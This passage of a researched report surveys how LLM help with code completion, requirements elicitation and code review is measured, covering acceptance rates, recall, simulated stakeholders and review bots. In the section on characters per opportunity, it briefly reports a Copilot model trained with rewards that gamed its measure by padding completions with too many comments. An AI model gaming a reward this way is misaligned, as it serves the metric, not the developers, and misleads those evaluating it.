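De Moor's team at JetBrains tested a similar filter on live users. Acceptance rates rose by 33 to 48% in relative terms, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from completion fell by 10 to 14%. That fall was not statistically significant, with 62 to 151 users in each group. The team also tested a model that stops some suggestions before the LLM generates them, with over 1,700 users in each group. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, and the share of completed code fell by 2.4%, which was a statistically significant fall. Both results go in the same direction as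 the invented example.

Filtering doesn't always reduce the number of accepted suggestions. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) used signs such as typing speed to predict when a developer would want a suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 18.4% (427 of 2,319 suggestions) to 34.2% (486 of 1,422), so developers accepted more suggestions although they saw fewer. Fewer interruptions may have made them more receptive. But this was a before-and-after comparison with only nine regular users, who may also have got used to the tool or moved on to different tasks.

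### Acceptance rates in recent deployments

Published acceptance rates vary widely. In the table below, the Google figure comes from *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), and the two JetBrains figures come from Semenkin's and de Moor's papers. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the in-house tool. The last row is from *Intuition to Evidence* (2025).

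| Deployment | Date | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, inline completion | published January 2025 | 38% |
| JetBrains, single-line completion on the user's own computer | tests in late 2023 and 2024 | 18% (C/C++) to 38% (Python and Go) |
| JetBrains, completion by a larger model in the cloud | published January 2026 | 31% |
| Large technology company, in-house completion tool | published January 2026 | about 10% |
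| One company's coding assistant, which also had a chat mode | 2025 | 4.7%, rising to 38% over six months |

The 10% is inferred from the accuracy scores that Jiang and colleagues report for the last fifth of their data. They studied about 66,000 logged suggestions (66,329 in the abstract, 66,239 in the body of the paper) from 113 developers on 12 projects over six months, and trained a small neural network to predict which suggestions developers would accept. The editor version and the developer's past acceptance ratio mattered far more than the other inputs. The length of the suggestion and the time of day made no notable difference.

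A team's acceptance rate depends on who is in the team. Ziegler and colleagues found in 2022 that American users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. The time itself explained little of the difference, because people who usually code at weekends accept more suggestions whenever they work.

Developers with newer versions of the editor accepted fewer suggestions. The company attributed this to the model's training on older code, which didn't reflect the libraries developers now used. A slow decline in a team's acceptance rate can therefore be a sign that the model needs an update.

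Comparing acceptance rates between tools is even riskier, because the denominators differ. JetBrains' cloud service shows developers only 31% of the suggestions it generates, and they accept 31% of those, or about 10% of all generated suggestions.

### Characters per opportunity and percentage of code written

Codeium, a vendor that competed with Copilot, published two alternative measures in 2024. The first, which Nick proposed in *The Golden Metrics*, is characters per opportunity:

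characters per opportunity = attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per accepted suggestion × characters per token

The attempt rate is the share of opportunities at which the tool tries to make a suggestion, and the feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the developer's screen. Multiplying the terms of the formula gives accepted characters divided by opportunities. In the filter example, with 4,000 opportunities and 50 characters per accepted suggestion, the measure would fall from 2.0 to 1.5, a loss that the acceptance rate did not show.

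Characters per opportunity also reflects speed. Codeium tested a model with 60% more weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and its acceptance rate was several points higher. But the model was slower, so developers had often kept typing before a suggestion appeared, and characters per opportunity fell until the engineers made the model faster.

Characters per opportunity can be gamed, although Nick claims that it can't. Codeium had a commercial reason to make that claim, since the post uses the measure to rank its own product above its rivals. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that an early version of a new Copilot model, trained with rewards, learned to make its completions longer by adding too many comments. If developers accept padded suggestions, characters per opportunity rises. The measure also fully counts code that the developer deletes a minute later. Vendors'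 figures are not comparable because they define an opportunity differently. Codeium counts every action in the editor, while Copilot in 2022 counted only suitable places.

Codeium's second measure is the percentage of code written, the share of characters in newly committed code that came from accepted suggestions. The company reported 44.6% for its users. Google reported 67%, but it divided accepted characters by the sum of accepted and manually typed characters. Suppose a developer accepts 600 characters, deletes 400 of them and types 400 by hand. Google's formula gives 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%. Codeium's gives 200 ÷ 600, or 33%, because it counts only characters that remain in the committed code. Codeium's formula better reflects what developers keep, but both have the weaknesses of any AI-written share.

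### Online A/B tests

An online A/B test is a randomised trial of two versions of a tool inside a live product, so it avoids most of the problems of comparing teams.

Semenkin and colleagues gave some users of JetBrains' pre-release editors only the standard completion, which proposes single names from a list. Others also got an AI model that completes whole lines. The main measure, the ratio of completed code, was the share of all characters written that came from any kind of completion. With the AI model, the ratio rose from 17% to 22% for Python and also rose for every other language tested. Because standard completion counts too, an AI suggestion that replaces a standard one adds nothing to the ratio. Google's 67% has no such baseline. The researchers found no significant increase in how often developers undid or deleted completions. People who volunteer for pre-release software are probably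 more interested in new features than most, so other users may gain less.

GitHub also relies on A/B tests and releases a new completion model only after statistically significant improvements. It originally trained Copilot to maximise acceptance rate, but found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many characters developers accept and keep. The model it announced in October 2025 scored 20% higher than its predecessor on that measure and had a 12% higher acceptance rate. Yet in its documentation for customers trying out Copilot, GitHub describes acceptance rate as a reflection of relevance and trust, which it calls key indicators of value.

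An A/B test that compares how many characters of code each model contributes can show that one model supplies more of the code than another. Developers could still take just as long to finish their work with either model.

### Checking and repairing accepted code

In 2022, Copilot's telemetry stopped tracking a suggestion after ten minutes, which now looks too short. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) traced 5,831 completions written by models from 2024 and early 2025 and accepted by 1,141 developers. The developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. On average, edits that removed a completion came 23.6 minutes after acceptance, and edits that changed what the code does came after 59.2 minutes. The researchers kept only completions whose later edits they could match to the original, so the 31% may not hold for accepted suggestions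 in general.

These figures are elapsed time, and a developer may have spent most of the 59 minutes on something else. To find out how long repairs take, a firm has to measure working time, for example by recording a few volunteers' screens and timing how long they spend reading, testing and correcting AI-completed code. This is laborious, but a few dozen hours of recordings would provide the reading time, which determined the result in the filter example.

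Telemetry takes less effort to collect but gives weaker evidence. JetBrains tracks the share of shown suggestions that developers actively dismiss by pressing Escape, clicking elsewhere or moving the cursor, and treats this cancel rate as a sign of annoyance. Researchers can also count deletions. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that the number of deletions grew by about 102 a month among users of AI coding tools and by 7.6 among non-users, although half of the developers surveyed thought they edited their code no more often than before. More deletions may mean that developers make more repairs or try out more ideas, and people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

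### Which measures still work for coding agents

An agent that writes a whole change doesn't wait for a pause in typing, so opportunities, shown rate, characters per opportunity and accepted characters per hour are no longer meaningful. Acceptance rate can still be calculated. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that an agent at Meta proposed nearly 1,600 repairs for failing tests in three months and that engineers accepted and merged 25.5% of them. The paper compares this with acceptance rates of 21 and 22% for completions. These rates measure different things, because an engineer can ignore a completion in a second or two but has to read a repair before rejecting it. Meta's system also discarded weak repairs before engineers saw them, so this rate also depends on a filter.

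Persistence carries over better to agents, provided the firm tracks the code for weeks after the merge, not just minutes. Liang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Baumann and colleagues in which developers retained 44% of agent-written code. The percentage of code written is easy to calculate for agents, but once they write nearly everything, it is close to 100% for every team and no longer distinguishes between teams. A/B tests remain valid if the outcome is a finished task. Checking and repair time becomes more important with agents, because reading the change may be most of the developer's remaining work.

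### A small set for completion

Teams that still use inline completion can make routine decisions with four measures, but they need trials that time whole tasks to decide whether to pay for a tool at all.

| Measure | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| Accepted characters still in the code after a day, per active hour, compared in an A/B test | Which model or setting to use |
| Accepted suggestions per active hour, together with the cancel rate | How readily the tool should show suggestions |
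| Acceptance rate of the same team over time, split by programming language | When to look for a fault or an outdated model |
| Minutes spent checking and repairing completed code, from a sample of recorded sessions | For which kinds of work to switch completion off |

The one-day window allows time for the late edits that Liang and colleagues found. Acceptance rate is in the set only to warn of problems, and managers should not set targets for it. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog told LeadDev for *The rise* (2025) that developers under pressure to accept more suggestions might stop looking for better solutions of their own.

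## How is LLM help with requirements elicitation measured?

Requirements elicitation means finding out what stakeholders need from a piece of software, including needs they don't think to state. Analysts use interviews, workshops, observation and existing documents, but most research on LLMs for elicitation concerns interviews. A code completion tool logs every suggestion it makes, but an interview with a clinic's receptionists, for example, leaves at most a recording and some notes, which don't show what the receptionists forgot to mention.

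Stakeholders state explicit requirements themselves, such as "patients should be able to move their appointments online". An implicit requirement is one they have but leave out, often because it seems obvious. For example, receptionists who have offered freed slots to the waiting list for years may no longer think of this as a rule, so the analyst has to ask about it without knowing that it exists.

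The output of elicitation is harder to score than code. Developers can run a program against its tests and get the same result each time. To score a list of requirements, someone would first have to know everything the stakeholders need, which is what elicitation was supposed to find out. Stakeholders also disagree, and they may approve a document because it reads well.

Errors in requirements are found late because the later checks usually start from the same list of requirements. If the waiting-list rule is missing, the developer writes code without it, the tests pass and the reviewer finds nothing wrong. A receptionist discovers the mistake after release, when a patient takes a slot that someone else had wanted for weeks. A coding agent can deliver the wrong feature much sooner, but somebody still has to notice the mistake.

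### Recall and precision

Researchers get around the scoring problem with a reference list, which they treat as the complete set of true requirements. They can then calculate two ratios:

elicitation recall = true requirements found ÷ all true requirements

precision = true requirements found ÷ all requirements recorded

Suppose the clinic's booking system has 20 true requirements, of which 12 are explicit and 8 implicit. An interviewer finds 15 of them:

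| Kind of requirement | True | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Implicit | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| All | 20 | 15 | 75% |

The interviewer also records 5 requirements that nobody at the clinic has, such as a loyalty scheme for frequent patients. The final document contains 20 requirements, 15 of them true, so its precision is also 75%.

The overall recall of 75% does not reflect the weak result for implicit requirements. A person who asked no questions and wrote down only what stakeholders volunteered could reach a recall of 60% (12 of 20) with perfect precision. Implicit recall is therefore a better measure of what the questions contributed. Precision matters because every false requirement may become a feature to build and maintain. Both recall and precision give the waiting-list rule and the colour of a button equal weight, so an organisation may want to weight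 requirements by importance.

### Mistakes, turns and ratings

Counting an interviewer's mistakes by type, as trainers of analysts have long done, needs no reference list. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) takes 14 types of mistake from earlier research. Five are failures to follow up, such as accepting an unclear answer or not asking about alternatives. The other nine concern the wording of a question, such as using jargon or asking the stakeholder to design the solution.

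Interviewers can use mistake counts to see what to change, but judges don't always see the same mistakes. An analyst and GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024, each checked 30 interview questions for all 14 types of mistake. They agreed on 81% of the 420 pairs of judgements, but on only 60% of those about whether the interviewer should have asked for clarification. An interviewer can also avoid every listed mistake and still miss a requirement, such as the waiting list.

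Efficiency is the number of turns or minutes per requirement found. If the interview in the example lasts an hour, each true requirement takes four minutes. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for LLM interviewers, uses the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), which gives more credit for earlier discoveries. A new implicit requirement found at turn *i* earns 1 ÷ log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 point at the first turn, 0.63 at the second and 0.29 at the tenth. TKQR is the total points divided by the highest total possible for an interview of that length.

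Suppose two chatbots each ask the clinic ten questions and find four of the eight implicit requirements. The one that finds them with its first four questions scores 2.56 ÷ 3.95 = 0.65, and the one that finds them with its last four scores 1.24 ÷ 3.95 = 0.31. A chatbot that stops after a single successful question gets a perfect 1.0 despite missing seven of the eight requirements, so TKQR is only useful alongside recall.

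Experts can also rate the finished document. They can judge its clarity from the text alone, but to judge its completeness they need to know which requirements are missing. A well-organised document may therefore get a higher completeness rating than it deserves.

### Rework traced to missed requirements

What an organisation most wants to know is how much work it has to redo because the analyst missed something. To measure this, the team gives every late change a cause. The important question is whether the need already existed at the time of the interview. These invented changes to the clinic's system show the distinction:

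| Late change | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Freed slots go to the waiting list first | Receptionists already worked this way, but nobody recorded it | Missed requirement |
| "24 hours before" becomes "one working day before" | The manager had meant working days from the start | Misunderstood requirement |
| The limit drops from 24 hours to 12 | The clinic changed its policy after release | New requirement |
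| Times are wrong after the clocks change | The requirement was right and the code was wrong | Coding fault |

The metric is the hours spent on changes in the first two rows, divided by all development hours on the feature. DORA's deployment rework rate would exclude much of this work, because a missed requirement is often filed later as an ordinary feature request rather than an incident.

This measure is available only months later, and it misses needs that never reach the developers, such as those of patients who give up on the page and telephone instead. Researchers can shorten the wait by changing a requirement on purpose. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 72 people trained in requirements each worked on one of two programming tasks. A third of them started coding at once, and the others first wrote a specification. All then received a changed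 requirement and predicted how much of their work it would affect. Such an experiment can measure how much rework a late change causes, but not how often analysts miss a requirement in practice.

### LLMREI's interviews with students

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested a chatbot that conducts the whole interview itself. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o with either short or long instructions. The short instructions were three sentences telling the model to ask about the business and the project, one question at a time. The long instructions added detailed guidelines from research on interviewing.

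The researchers held 33 text interviews, most of them with computer science students. Each student read a description of a hair salon or a chain of ski resorts and then played a representative of that business. The researchers had drawn up a reference list of requirements from each description, 8 for the salon and 12 for the resorts. Two reviewers read the summary of each interview and marked each requirement on the list as fully, partly or not elicited.

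With the short instructions, the chatbot fully elicited 60.9% of the requirements and partly elicited another 12.8%. The published headline figure of 73.7% is the sum of the two. For a team that needs complete requirements, 60.9% is the more relevant figure.

Participants also rated how much they agreed that each of a list of common mistakes had occurred in the interviews. They disagreed in 64% of the ratings for the long instructions and 59% for the short ones. The long version did slightly better on mistakes but found no more requirements, so an organisation that chose its chatbot by these ratings would not necessarily get the one with better recall.

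Korn and colleagues compared the mistake ratings with those of 18 interviews from an earlier study, conducted by students after training on common mistakes, and found them similar. But they had no recall figure for human interviewers, so it is unclear whether 61% is good. An experienced analyst might have found nearly all the requirements in these fairly simple scenarios, or might have run out of time.

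The reference lists are another weakness, because the researchers took the requirements from a description the students had just read. A real salon owner has never seen her working habits written down. The interviews therefore test whether the chatbot raises the right topics more than whether it can uncover knowledge that people find hard to put into words.

The researchers also didn't measure precision. About 15% of the questions asked under the short instructions introduced ideas that the participant hadn't mentioned, such as loyalty programmes. Some participants welcomed these suggestions. A good one can uncover a real need, but suggestions can also lead a polite stakeholder to agree to something the business will never use.

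### ReqElicitGym and the interview ontology

Interviews with people are slow and hard to repeat, so ReqElicitGym replaces the stakeholder with an LLM. Jin and colleagues started from 101 website descriptions from an existing coding benchmark. Annotators turned each description into a full specification, then wrote a vaguer opening request that kept the main functions and left out the details. The 632 omitted details became the implicit requirements. They concern interaction (how users operate the site), content (what it displays) or style (how it looks).

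Each interview begins with the opening request. The interviewing model can ask one question per turn for up to 20 turns, and may stop early. An LLM judge decides whether each question concerns one of the remaining implicit requirements. If it does, the simulated stakeholder reveals that requirement. Otherwise, the stakeholder answers that the matter isn't important.

The abstract and results cover seven models, although one sentence in the paper mentions six. All seven did poorly. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest implicit recall, at 32%, and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, at 8%. No model found more than about 1% of the style requirements. When the researchers let DeepSeek V3.2 write out its reasoning before each question, its average interview shortened from 11.4 turns to 5.7 and its recall fell to 19%, but its TKQR rose from 0.35 to 0.41.

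The same research group then built OntoAgent, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Chat to Interview*. Its ontology, or organised set of concepts, is a tree of topics to consider when interviewing website owners. The top level contains interaction, content and style. The next level contains functions such as search, and the level below that contains details to settle for each function, such as filters and the order of results. An LLM builds the lower levels from sample website descriptions.

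During the interview, the agent works through the tree as follows:

1. It ranks the branches by their relevance to the opening request.
2. Before each question, it ranks the remaining details again in the light of the answers so far.
3. It picks the top detail, and the LLM words a question about it.
4. It drops branches that the stakeholder rejects. For example, if the site needs no login, the agent asks nothing more about passwords.

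With GPT-5.1, OntoAgent reached an implicit recall of 69% in ReqElicitGym. The researchers added its parts one at a time to see what each contributed. The plain model scored 13%. Adding the tree raised this to 41%, the initial ranking to 58%, the repeated ranking to 64%, and the dropping of branches to 69%.

The next table compares the plain models with the same models inside OntoAgent, except that the GPT row uses GPT-5.2 for the plain result and GPT-5.1 for the agent.

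| Model | Implicit recall, plain | Implicit recall, OntoAgent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 / GPT-5.1 | 13% | 69% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 63% |

DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest among the plain models but lowest inside the agent. The plain models' low scores evidently owe a lot to their instructions. Simpler changes also helped. LLMREI's three-sentence prompt scored 39% in the same environment, and a prompt that included the interviewer mistakes from Shen and colleagues scored 52%. Part of LLMREI's gain may come from being allowed to ask two related questions in one turn. ReqElicitGym's results therefore don't show that models of early 2026 could find only a third of implicit requirements.

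OntoAgent's 69% may be too favourable for a different reason. The agent built its tree from the training part of the coding benchmark whose test part supplied the 101 scenarios. The two parts share no scenarios, so the agent did not see the answers in advance, but their descriptions are of the same type and tend to specify the same sorts of detail. The top level of the tree also matches the three categories that the annotators used. This helps explain why OntoAgent found 55% of the style requirements when the next-best method found 17%. A tree of common website features might well not include the clinic's waiting-list rule, which comes from the way its receptionists work.

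Neither paper measures precision, and false requirements are unlikely to arise in the environment because the simulated stakeholder should confirm only what is on the list. OntoAgent can ask "Do you need ...?" about one feature after another, and a wrong guess only uses up a turn. A real manager might say yes to half of those features without needing them.

The researchers also tried OntoAgent with six students, who played stakeholders in the salon and ski scenarios. The students rated its effectiveness at 5.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.11 for the best alternative. These are impressions from very few people, and the researchers did not report how many requirements the agent found in those sessions.

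### Can an LLM stand in for a stakeholder?

Jin and colleagues checked their simulated stakeholder against people by replaying the interviewer's side of 33 earlier conversations (555 turns) and comparing what the LLM revealed with what the human participants had revealed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73. The LLM disclosed a requirement in 8% of the cases where the person had kept it back, and did not disclose one in 13% of the cases where the person had.

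The agreement is good, but 15 of the 33 conversations are about a salon and 18 are about a ski resort, the same split as in the LLMREI study. The "real users" were therefore almost certainly the students who played stakeholders in that study. The check shows that an LLM with a list of requirements behaves much like a student who has just read a description of them, but not that either behaves like a real stakeholder, such as a receptionist. A replay also can't show how a conversation would have continued after the LLM gave a different answer.

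Studies of customer-service tasks give more reason for caution about simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little of the frustration or ambiguity of real users, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulated users were also poorer substitutes for some groups of people, notably speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

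These were not requirements interviews, and ReqElicitGym's simulated stakeholder follows stricter rules about what to reveal. A person might volunteer the waiting-list rule while answering a question about something else, which would make real interviews easier, but might also contradict a colleague or misunderstand the question, which would make them harder. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

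Simulated interviews are more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot under identical conditions, but the resulting ranking can still be wrong. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately biased a simulated user to give one agent more favourable feedback. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four evaluation suites tested detected it. A firm that selects an interview chatbot in simulation should repeat the final comparison with some of its own stakeholders.

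### Analysts who work with a model

Like a coding benchmark score, a chatbot's recall when it interviews alone does not measure how much it would help an employer's analysts. An analyst may already ask most of the same questions, or may ignore the chatbot's good suggestions and accept its bad ones.

Shen and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o writes follow-up questions, using excerpts from 14 real interviews about services such as apartment and clinic finders. GPT-4o wrote the next question for 20 excerpts. Online raters scored its questions slightly higher than the interviewers' own, but the differences were not statistically significant. In another test, GPT-4o and an analyst each rewrote questions to avoid a specified mistake, and raters preferred GPT-4o's version in 87 of 128 pairs (68%).

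The raters were members of the public, not analysts, and nobody asked a stakeholder the new questions. A clear and relevant question can still elicit only what the analyst already knows. The human interviewers also had to think of questions during a live conversation, while the model received a tidy transcript. That difference is part of the tool's appeal, but it makes the first test a poor comparison of skill.

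*AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) applied the idea to live video interviews. The system used GPT-5 mini to write a script beforehand, track which topics the conversation had covered and suggest follow-up questions on request. The interviewers were graduate students with at least a year in industry, and the stakeholders regularly used the kind of app being discussed.

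| | 21 interviews with AI, no training | 22 interviews with training, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Script quality, out of 100 | 92.8 | 74.8 |
| Share of scripted questions covered | 86% | 69% |
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Follow-up questions per topic | 3.43 | 1.15 |

The groups differed in both AI help and training, and students weren't randomly assigned to them, so the design can't isolate the effect of the AI. The script scores also favour the AI somewhat, because the researchers drew both the model's rules and the scoring scheme from the literature on good interviewing. The most interesting result is the trade of breadth for depth. More follow-up questions might uncover the waiting-list rule, but an interview with five fewer topics might never get to waiting lists. The study had no reference list, so it can't show which approach has better recall.

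An LLM can also make people worse at the related task of checking written requirements for warning signs, such as vague words and contradictions. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 bachelor's students inspect one document with ChatGPT (GPT-4o or GPT-4.1) and one without. With ChatGPT, the students detected the warning signs less accurately and were not significantly faster. Those who started with ChatGPT also improved less between the two sessions. Experienced analysts may be better than these novices at recognising bad suggestions.

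Professionals took part in a small experiment by Salgado Neto, Araujo and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation*. Two groups of three discussed a fictitious room-booking system, one without AI and one on a platform where GPT-4.1 models wrote up the discussion. The researchers also had an LLM write requirements directly from the scenario, and again from a transcript of the first group's discussion. Two specialists then rated the four documents:

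| Document | Completeness | Clarity | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion, written up by the group | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Discussion on the platform, written up by the LLM | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| LLM alone, from the scenario | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Transcript of the first group, written up by the LLM | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The most informative comparison is between the document the group wrote and the one the LLM wrote from the group's transcript, because both came from the same discussion. The completeness rating was 3.5 for the group's document and 5.0 for the LLM's. The group may have mentioned requirements that it then failed to write down, or the LLM may have added plausible ones that nobody had mentioned. Without a reference list of requirements, we can't tell from the specialists' ratings which happened. The differences could also be due to chance, since each method produced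 only one document. Participants on the AI platform found the process clearer, but reported about the same mental effort as the other group (3.3 against 3.0).

Some comparisons of LLMs with experts involve no elicitation. *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), by Hymel and Johnson of the software company Crowdbotics, is one example. Fifty people submitted written ideas for software, and GPT-4 and a freelance expert each turned an idea into a list of features without being able to ask questions. The submitters rated GPT-4's lists 1.12 points higher out of 10 for how well they matched the original idea, with no significant difference in completeness.

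The study also reports that GPT-4 was 720 times faster than the expert. The researchers had fixed the expert's working time at one hour, so this figure means only that the model took about five seconds. An analyst allowed to ask two questions might have produced a much better list.

### Evidence on time and later quality

There is little direct evidence on working analysts. *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practitioners between November 2024 and March 2025. About 130 people started the survey and 57 finished it. More than half of the respondents had used generative AI for elicitation, and these users named time savings most often as a benefit. They also complained of invented or simplistic output that they had to review. The survey relies on self-report and does not estimate hours saved or lost.

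Better figures exist for the writing that follows elicitation, once someone has found out what the stakeholders need. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Use Case Model Generation from Software Requirements* (2025), software engineers used an LLM to turn requirements into use case models, which describe how people will interact with a system. They needed 60% less time on average, and the quality was comparable. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025) reports that LLM-written specifications also saved time in a project at an IT consulting company, compared with the analysts' usual process.

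The published recall figures come from role-play or simulation, and the studies with working professionals measure opinions or document quality. No one appears to have published a randomised trial that times working analysts with and without an LLM and then follows their projects to count missed requirements.

An organisation can collect some of this evidence itself. For each interview, it can record which model was used, what kind of help it gave, and how many minutes the analyst spent on preparation, the conversation, writing up and checking the LLM's output. It can also record whether each requirement was volunteered by the stakeholder, or came from the analyst's own question or a suggestion by the LLM. Stakeholders can later strike out requirements they don't have, and the share that remains is an estimate of precision. Because interviews are separate pieces of work, a team can toss a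 coin to decide which ones use the LLM.

Recall is harder to measure because a real project has no complete list of requirements to check against. For a small sample of projects, a second analyst can interview the same stakeholders without seeing the first analyst's notes. Suppose the first finds 15 true requirements, the second finds 12, and 9 appear on both lists. If the second analyst's 12 are treated as a sample of all true requirements, the first analyst's estimated recall is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, and the estimated total is 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20. This method, called capture–recapture, assumes that the interviews are independent and that every requirement is equally easy to find. Implicit requirements break the second assumption because both analysts tend to miss the same ones, so the true recall is probably below 75%. Some of the requirements both analysts missed will show up later, when the team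 traces late changes back to them.

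## How is LLM help with review, testing and maintenance measured?

Teams review, test and maintain code mainly to prevent later problems, so mistakes in this work, such as missed requirements, are often discovered late. A reviewer who reads a change in five minutes instead of thirty saves time immediately, but if the reviewer missed a fault, the team may find out only weeks later, when two of the clinic's patients arrive for the same appointment.

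### Five measures of code review

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Time to first review | Hours from the moment a pull request is ready until someone other than the author responds |
| Total review time | Hours from the same moment until approval |
| Share of AI comments acted on | AI comments that led to a repair ÷ all AI comments |
| False alarm rate | AI comments about problems that don't exist ÷ all AI comments |
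| Escaped defects | Defects found after the merge ÷ all defects found in the same changes |

Total review time is mostly waiting, so a team that wants to measure review effort also has to record the minutes reviewers spend reviewing. The measured share of defects that escape review depends on how long the team keeps counting them. If reviewers find 12 defects in a month's changes and users find 3 more by the end of the next month, the share is 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. If users find a fourth later, it rises to 4 ÷ 16, or 25%.

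Teams that measure time to first review need a rule for whether bot comments count. A review bot usually comments within minutes, so counting its comments will make the time drop sharply even if no colleague has looked at the code. The measure also leaves out changes with no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. An average time to first review would cover only the other 39%, so a team should always report the share of changes reviewed next to it.

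### Beko's review bot

The home appliance maker Beko began using a review bot in November 2023. The bot combined the open-source tool Qodo PR Agent with a GPT-4 model and commented on each pull request, while colleagues could still review as before. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) covers three projects with 4,335 pull requests, of which the bot had reviewed 1,568.

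From May 2024, authors had to label every comment. Of 1,408 comments by the bot, they marked 73.8% "resolved", meaning they had implemented the suggestion. They marked 21.3% "won't fix", the label for comments that were faulty or impossible to implement, so this share is a rough upper estimate of the false alarm rate. The resolved share was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

These labels probably overstate how many problems were fixed. The pull requests received only 88 commits between the bot's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after that. About 1,040 comments were labeled "resolved", so the 157 commits would have had to address six or seven each on average, yet the bot left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have clicked "resolved" when another label was correct. Developers in a hurry had a reason to do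 so, since the label removed an obstacle to merging.

The average time until a pull request closed rose after the bot arrived, but not in every project:

| Project | Before the bot | With the bot |
|---|---|---|
| E-commerce portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| Enterprise management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| AI solutions hub | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min |

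All four differences are statistically significant. Human reviewers left 0.31 comments per pull request before and 0.28 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance, so the bot's comments added to theirs rather than replacing them. Pull request authors had nearly 13 times as many comments to deal with, which could easily explain the extra hours. But this is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the data come largely from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. The combined average would also rise if more of the later pull requests came from the slow third project.

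Beko's longer reviews could still be worthwhile if they prevent faults. Fourteen of the 22 practitioners who answered a survey saw a minor improvement in code quality, but the study did not count escaped defects, so its data can't show whether the extra review time reduced them.

### Comments that lead to repairs

Other companies have looked for changes in the code instead of asking authors to label comments. Google's AutoCommenter checks code against the company's written best practices. Developers gave explicit feedback on only about 10% of its comments, so *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) compared later versions of the files and estimated that developers had resolved about 40%. At Atlassian, 38.7% of an LLM reviewer's comments led to changes in later commits. Both figures are far below Beko's 73.8%, but the difference may come from the counting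 method rather than the quality of the tools. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) lists other outcomes that industrial studies treat as signs of usefulness, such as whether human reviewers forward the AI's comments to the author.

A change to the code doesn't prove a repair either. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that accepts a quantity of −3 when it should reject every number that isn't positive. After a reviewer points this out, the following happens:

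1. Someone reformats the line. The review platform marks the comment as outdated, but the function behaves as before.
2. The author makes the function reject negative numbers. It still accepts zero.
3. The author moves the check into a helper function and gets it right.
4. A later change to the helper lets zero in again.

A team could have counted the comment as resolved at any of the four steps, but only the third version is correct. In artificial revision histories of small Python programs, a rule that relied on outdated lines wrongly classified the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. Alenezi built these traps into the histories deliberately, so the figure doesn't show how often they occur in real projects. Alenezi proposes turning the reviewer's comment into small tests and rerunning them whenever the code they depend on changes. This detected 80 to 88%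 of the problems that came back, depending on how the tests were written.

Developers may also act on advice that makes the code worse. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted suggestions from human reviewers at a rate 39.9 percentage points higher than suggestions from AI agents. Adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human suggestions. One AI product, Greptile, was an exception, since code became slightly simpler on average after developers adopted its suggestions. A team that picks a review tool by the share of comments developers act on would miss this difference in complexity.

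### False alarms

The false alarm rate in the first table has the number of comments as its denominator. Benchmark studies often use the number of correct programs instead, which gives a much lower figure for the same reviewer. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had six LLM reviewers judge whether programs were correct. The reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. They wrongly accepted about 1% of defective programs in both cases.

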